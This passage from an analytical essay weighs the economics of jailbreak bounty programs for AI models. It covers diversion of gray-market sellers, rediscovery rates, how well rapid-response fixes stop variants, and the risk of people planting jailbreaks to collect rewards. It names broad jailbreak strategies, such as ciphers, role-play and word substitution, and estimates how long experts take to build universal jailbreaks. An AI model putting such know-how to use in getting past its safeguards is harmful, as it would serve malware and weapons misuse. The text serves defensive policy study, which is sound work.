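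Cost per diverted seller is the wrong measure for the first three aims, because a paid report is just as useful for finding a weak point when the person would have reported it anyway. A program can be useful even if nobody wins. If a developer would otherwise have hired testers at $75 an hour, 1,000 hours of failed attacks by outsiders would save it $75,000, with no awards to pay. Vetting also makes sense for this purpose, because the developer wants a limited number of competent people and doesn't want its test questions to leak.

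Anthropic says it wants itself and its safety partners to find major jailbreaks first, so that it can fix them before malicious actors use them. A developer can do this without persuading any seller to leave the gray market. But a test with a small group shows only how well the safeguards hold up against that group. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reports 0DIN's claim that 11 jailbreaks already in its catalog worked on Fable 5 on the day the model was released.

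This doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about its 1,000 hours of testing, because Hall doesn't say any of the 11 was universal. 0DIN sells a tool for scanning models, so it benefits when old jailbreaks still work. Hall also blames Pliny's jailbreak for the government's suspension of Fable 5, while Anthropic and Axios trace the suspension to Amazon's report. Still, if the count is right, outsiders had working techniques that Anthropic's biology program wasn't designed to collect.

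The fourth aim comes closest to diversion, but the program serves it poorly. Someone who sees a jailbreak on a forum has to go through the application process before reporting it, and Anthropic doesn't say whether an already public jailbreak can count as novel. A public form without an application would serve this aim better.

### Higher awards and more winners

Raising the cap is the simplest change, but most of the extra money would go to people who would have reported anyway. Suppose Anthropic doubled its award to $70,000 and diverted three sellers, rather than the two in the original example. It would pay 83 people a total of $5.81 million, spending an extra $2.94 million to divert one more seller.

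A higher award may be worthwhile if it persuades more skilled people to look for jailbreaks, as Google's increase seems to have done for its most valuable bugs. But a bounty program still won't outbid a buyer who expects to make a fortune from one jailbreak.

Paying several winners would help people who finish second. If five equally fast finders compete for a single $50,000 prize, each has at most a 20% chance of winning, so the prize is worth no more than $10,000 to each. Once someone has won, a finder with a different technique may prefer a buyer's offer.

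The developer could promise the full award for every different technique, but it would then have to decide what counts as different, since friends could submit small variations on one prompt. Paying a fifth of the award for duplicates would reassure an honest finder who came second, but if the award were $50,000, five friends submitting the same technique could collect $90,000. A smaller payment for duplicates would reduce this problem but give finders less reason to report a technique instead of selling it.

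### Open entry

Letting anyone submit a jailbreak would reach people like Dana, and perhaps some sellers, but it could also bring in many worthless reports. Curl ended its bounty for that reason. According to Stenberg, more than 15% of the reports curl received before 2025 described real security flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. Many of the bad reports were "AI slop," long and plausible text written by a language model about a flaw that didn't exist.

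Three or four members of curl's security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At a 5% success rate, the team has to check 20 reports to find one real flaw, which takes between 30 and 240 hours of work in total. At $50 an hour, even 30 hours would cost $1,500, more than the average of $1,220 curl had paid per flaw by late 2024.

Stenberg tried several less drastic remedies first. LWN, a free-software news site, reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

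Stenberg decided against charging an entry fee because refunds and international payments would create more work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He says reports dropped sharply after curl stopped paying. They later rose to record numbers, but about 15% to 16% were real again. The reward was probably attracting many of the bad reports, though better AI tools may explain part of the recovery in quality.

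Over the same year, reports to three other projects that paid bounties, Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Jailbreak reports should also be easier to check than curl's. A developer can run the submitted prompt automatically and discard it if the model refuses, whereas someone at curl had to read each argument and work out what was wrong with it. An automated grader can still make mistakes, and some people would try to fool it with answers that look dangerous but are wrong, so a human expert would have to check the reports that pass.

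Anthropic has already tried a limited version of open submission. The forum post describes a public form from May 2025 that asked for universal jailbreaks and included one biological weapons question as a test. The post says that Anthropic promised to respond to successful submissions within seven days but didn't explicitly offer money.

A more serious problem with open entry is that participants get a free copy of the guarded model and permission to attack it. If anyone could join, Leo could develop a jailbreak in the program without risking a ban and then sell it. The forum post's proposed trial environment would reduce this risk if newcomers had to succeed there before joining the real program. Curl's experience suggests that developers might not need to admit many people. Harry Sintonen alone submitted 25 of its first 69 paid reports.

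### Public credit after a fix

Letting finders publish once the developer has fixed the problem would appeal to people who want recognition, without raising the award for each report, but it would do little to attract Leo. If it persuaded 10 of the 15 publishers in the original example to report first, the program would pay 92 people a total of $3.22 million. It would still have diverted only two sellers, so the cost per diverted seller would rise to $1.6 million.

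But that measure leaves out the publishers, whose jailbreaks anyone can use for free. If the program is credited with diverting all 12 people, it costs about $268,000 per person. Malicious services have relied on public prompts before, so delaying ten publications until after a fix could hurt those services more than diverting two sellers would.

Publishing a jailbreak is risky even after a fix, because a fix on one model doesn't protect the others. Hall reports that 130 of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. A technique that no longer works on the newest model may therefore still work on an older one, and perhaps on a competitor's. If Dana published her full prompt after Anthropic's fix, a jailbreak-as-a-service operator could try it on Grok the same day.

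Anthropic could reduce this risk by naming the finder and describing the technique only in general terms, as it did after the 2025 challenge. HackerOne listed ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones among the winning strategies, a description too vague to give a seller a working prompt. Finders who want to publish every detail would still be unhappy, but many might settle for being able to tell future clients that they had broken the developer's best model and have the developer confirm it.

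## Whether paying for one report takes jailbreaks off the market

A bounty that never tempts Leo can still ruin the jailbreak he sold to a malicious service, if Dana independently finds the same technique and reports it. This is the best defense of a program that diverts nobody, and its strength depends on two numbers:

share of traded jailbreaks removed = share that bounty hunters also find × share of those, and of their close variants, that a fix stops

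The formula includes variants because an operator whose prompt stops working will probably try rewording it first. If hunters also find 10% of the jailbreaks on sale, and a fix stops 60% of those and their variants, the program removes 6% of the trade. If hunters find 50% and a fix stops 90%, it removes 45%. All four inputs are assumptions, chosen to represent a weak case and a strong one.

### How often two people find the same flaw

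The best evidence on the first factor comes from software, where two 2017 studies reached very different estimates of how often flaws are rediscovered. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a report from the American research institute RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. The median share of the group's stock whose underlying flaws other people had since found and made public was 0.87% over 90 days, 5.76% over one year and 40% over the full 14 years.

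*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used vendors' bug records to measure how often different people report the same flaw. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. At least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them, with rates ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. OpenSSL's low rate may partly reflect poor records. Two groups found its Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project credits only one of them.

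The figures from *Taking Stock* come from a revised version. The original, published in July 2017, included some duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated automatically. Removing these and making other corrections lowered Chrome's rate by about three percentage points, to 10.8%. Herr and colleagues also dropped their estimate that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and others had rediscovered.

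Herr and colleagues dispute RAND's low rates, especially the one for the first 90 days. In their own data, the rate after three months was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android. They point out that only about 127 of RAND's exploits had accurate dates, and that outsiders can't check the data.

But the studies also measured different things. Ablon and Bogart counted how many of the flaws a skilled group was keeping for private use became public, while Herr and colleagues counted second reports of flaws that someone had already reported. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the method in Ablon and Bogart's RAND study can't detect a rival who finds the same flaw and keeps it secret. This limitation matters to a government deciding whether to keep flaws secret, but it matters little here, because a developer can fix a jailbreak only if somebody reveals it.

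RAND's question is therefore closer to Leo's situation, but its sample is not. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private exploit developers and people who publish look for different flaws and use different methods. Sellers of malicious chatbots are much less specialized than private exploit developers, and some have used prompts that were already public, so their jailbreaks probably overlap more with what bounty hunters find.

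The exploits that RAND's group bought from outsiders may be a better comparison, because they had at least been sold. They lasted an average of 1.4 years before becoming public, compared with 6.9 years for all the exploits. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an executive at the exploit broker Exodus said he found the 6.9-year figure hard to believe. In his experience, the average was closer to one year, with a range from one month to three years.

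If the risk of exposure is constant over time and bought exploits last 1.4 years on average, about 16% of them become public within 90 days. The table compares this with the other three-month rates. Three months is a reasonable limit for jailbreaks because the template that Group-IB followed on a criminal forum needed replacing after about that long.

| Software evidence | Found by others within three months | Removed if a fix stops 60% | Removed if a fix stops 90% |
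|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, all exploits | 0.87% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Chrome | 9.5% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| RAND, bought exploits (constant risk assumed) | About 16% | About 10% | About 14% |
| Android | 20.2% | 12% | 18% |

Most of these results are closer to the weak case than to the strong one. To remove 45% of traded jailbreaks, bounty hunters would have to find them more than twice as often as people rediscovered flaws in Android.

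### Whether jailbreaks are scarce or plentiful

Suppose a model has ten universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and bounty hunters report five of them. Leo's jailbreak has a 50% chance of being among the five. If the model has 1,000 and bounty hunters still report five, the chance is 0.5%. Leo can also replace a lost jailbreak more easily when there are 995 left than when there are five.

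Ablon and Bogart say their low rates could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. If jailbreaks are plentiful, a seller loses little when one of his is fixed, because he can find another. If they are hard to find, hunters may rarely report one, but each fix could leave him searching for months.

Some flaws are much easier to find than others. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programs for other companies, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, a bounty removes cheap jailbreaks more often than the most expensive ones. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, Rescorla (2005) cites an argument that testing a large system quickly reaches diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. Similarly, the simulation that Moussouris presented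 in 2015 had a rediscovery rate of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for mature software. A bounty may therefore remove many traded jailbreaks in its first months and far fewer later.

Leading models still seem to have plenty of jailbreaks for skilled people to find. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, often in cooperation with their developers, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined. Its biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. The institute also reports that an exercise with Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. That number may include many successful uses of the same few tricks, so a developer might not need 62,000 separate fixes.

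### How many hours a replacement takes

The institute's timings give a rough idea of how quickly an expert could replace a jailbreak that a developer had fixed. Its testers attacked the biology safeguards of two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known technique to the first model, but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the second, which took more than seven hours.

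The time a jailbreak takes also varies by subject. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, said that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took five hours, while other harmful content took ten minutes. By May 2026, safeguards against hacking requests had apparently become harder to break. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

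All of these measurements predate Fable 5 and cover some of the best attackers in the world. The institute expects a novice to take far longer. Anthropic's public challenge, which produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, also suggests this.

Seven hours of expert work at $75 an hour costs $525. For a seller who could hire someone that good, replacing a jailbreak would be a minor expense, even if he made only $5,600 a month. But the same expert could earn $35,000 from Anthropic, or $5,000 an hour, if the company admitted her to its bounty program and accepted her jailbreak as novel. Most sellers probably can't hire anyone with these skills, so they take much longer to find a replacement or switch to a model with weaker defenses. Automated search could make replacements cheaper for both sides, since the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique in February 2026 that generates universal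 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How far a fix reaches

The classifier that Anthropic trained after Amazon's report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The company hasn't published how often reworded versions of the technique succeed, which is what a seller would care about.

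*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a fix based on a few examples stops variants. The researchers gave the defender one successful jailbreak from each of up to six strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers trained a classifier on these imitations and on harmless chats to screen prompts before they reach the main model.

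The best version reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of unseen variants, such as requests written in a different code from those used in training, by 93.6%. Without the imitations, an average of 12% of attacks across both tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with them. Simple text filters worked well on the original strategies but much less well on the variants.

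These results favor the strong case, but the researchers chose the variants themselves, whereas a seller can keep changing his prompt until something works. Suppose a fix cuts the average success rate of a technique's variants from 50% to 3%. A seller who tries 50 independent variants once each still has a 78% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97^50). If 3% of variants work nearly every time, he has a product to sell again, but if every variant works 3% of the time, the prompt he found will usually fail for his customers. The average success rate is about the same in both cases, so a developer should also test how many variants remain reliable.

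The study also had easier conditions than a developer faces now. It used models from 2024 and measured false alarms on ordinary chats from which others had already filtered inappropriate content. That test probably understates how often the defense would raise false alarms on security engineers, whose legitimate requests can look like attacks. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defense works may design new attacks to get around it.

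How quickly the developer fixes a reported jailbreak also matters. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response is better suited to misuse that takes a long series of requests than to cases where one answer could do serious damage. A fix next week would stop most of the future use by a jailbreak-as-a-service customer who wants phishing emails every day, but it may come too late for someone who needed only one piece of information about a weapon.

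### Jailbreaks that would have failed anyway

A report should get credit only for how much sooner it gets a jailbreak blocked. If Leo's prompt would have worked for two months before a routine update blocked it, and Dana's report gets it blocked after one month, the report prevents half of the prompt's sales.

Many jailbreaks stop working even without a targeted fix. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 models from OpenAI and Meta and found that newer models in the same family were generally less vulnerable. 0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 suggest that one release can disable a modest share of jailbreaks and the next can disable most of them. If all the jailbreaks counted for the later models also worked on Opus 4.7, 70% of the original set still worked on Opus 4.8 and 8% still worked on Fable 5.

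Some prompts are much more durable. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that only 151 of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, or 4.7%, worked at least nine times in ten on every one of the related models tested. A reliable prompt was less likely to carry over to a model with a different base model, the underlying system that developers train to behave in particular ways. A release built on a new base model should therefore be a bigger threat to a seller than an update to the old one.

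These findings also suggest that a developer should most value reports of the durable 4.7% of prompts, which could work for years and on several companies' models. A prompt that would fail at next month's release isn't worth much. A developer could test each submission on its older models and on its next model before release, and pay a bonus if the prompt works on all of them.

### What the award adds

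An award takes more jailbreaks off the market only if it leads people to search more or report sooner than they would have without it. Suppose unpaid reports would have covered 10% of traded jailbreaks, and the award brings in 20% more reports, about what the software studies predict from doubling a bounty. If coverage rises in proportion, it reaches 12%. If fixes stop 90% of the jailbreaks covered, the award raises the share of traded jailbreaks removed from 9% to 10.8%, a gain of 1.8 percentage points.

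The paid programs also cover only biology, so their reports hurt most known sellers only if the same technique works on hacking requests and the developer extends the fix to those requests. Anthropic's unpaid channel covers cyber jailbreaks, which are closer to what sellers use, so its reports may remove more traded jailbreaks than the $35,000 program does.

Even a perfect fix applies only to the model the developer hosts, so it doesn't affect Grok or an uncensored model running on a seller's own server. A stolen account also remains useful for any request that doesn't need a jailbreak.

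To describe the whole criminal trade, the formula therefore needs a third factor, the share of services that depend on a jailbreak. In the 2023 study of malicious services, four of the nine working services depended on one. With that share, paying for one report would disrupt 20% of services in the strong case (0.45 × 4/9) and less than 3% in the weak case. Some of the affected operators would then switch to a free model and stay in business.

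Taking a jailbreak off the market matters more when no free downloadable model can do the same work. The UK AI Security Institute's report, citing outside data, put downloadable models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. A developer that keeps closing jailbreaks during those months gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can get the same abilities without a jailbreak. The developer gains very little by closing jailbreaks used for phishing emails, because downloadable models already write those well enough.

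### Paying for jailbreaks already in circulation

A developer could raise the first factor by paying people to report jailbreaks that sellers are already using. A customer of BRUTUS, the service that rents out jailbreak templates, could send the developer the templates he had paid for, without having to rediscover them. If one customer does this each time the seller releases a new template, nearly all of the seller's templates will reach the developer. That share is far higher than the rate of independent discovery in any of the software studies.

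Faster reports would also reduce what a seller can afford to pay for a jailbreak. In the earlier pricing example, a jailbreak with a 50% monthly chance of failing was worth $14,000. If paid informants raised that chance to 90%, the jailbreak would be worth about $7,800. People who hire jailbreakers would then offer Leo less, even if he hadn't heard of the bounty.

Anthropic says its program is partly meant to collect reports of public jailbreaks, but it offers money only for novel ones. The UK AI Security Institute's report mentions a "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme" as one way to identify common attacks spreading online and defend against them, but gives no prices or rules.

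Developers can also find some of these jailbreaks without paying informants. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), a study of how to detect attacks as they change, describes JailbreakChat, a site that collected universal jailbreaks from early 2023 to 2024. Users voted for or against prompts based on whether they worked, and could change their votes later, which gave developers a free, rough guide to which prompts to fix first. A developer could also subscribe to jailbreak frameworks itself. Ten subscriptions at $200 a month, the top of Group-IB's price range, would cost $24,000 a year, less than one maximum award from Anthropic, although the money would go to the sellers. Paid informants are therefore most useful for private groups that a developer's own staff can't enter.

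The main danger is that people will plant jailbreaks in order to report them. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 for each circulating jailbreak. Dana has a technique that works for malware but not for biology, so reporting it privately earns her nothing. She could post it on a forum under another name, then report it a day later and collect $1,000. In the meantime, anyone on the forum could use it. Herr and colleagues report a milder version of this trick in software bounties, where people sometimes submit the same flaw under several aliases.

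Sellers could also abuse the payment. Leo could sell a template until customers began to complain that it was failing, then report it under another name and collect $1,000. The developer would still get a jailbreak to fix, but it would be paying Leo on top of what he had already earned from sales.

The best protection is to make private reporting pay more than planting. If Dana could get $1,500 for reporting her malware jailbreak before anyone else saw it, she would have no reason to post it for $1,000. This would require developers to pay for narrow and cyber jailbreaks, which current programs don't do. A developer that won't pay for private reports of these jailbreaks shouldn't pay for them once they are public.

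The developer could also pay only if its records show that several unrelated accounts were using the technique before the report arrived. Planters could fake this with stolen accounts, but the extra work would make a $1,000 payment less attractive. The developer should pay the same amount however widely the jailbreak has spread. A larger award for a more popular jailbreak would give planters a reason to advertise, even though it would seem to match the harm the jailbreak does.
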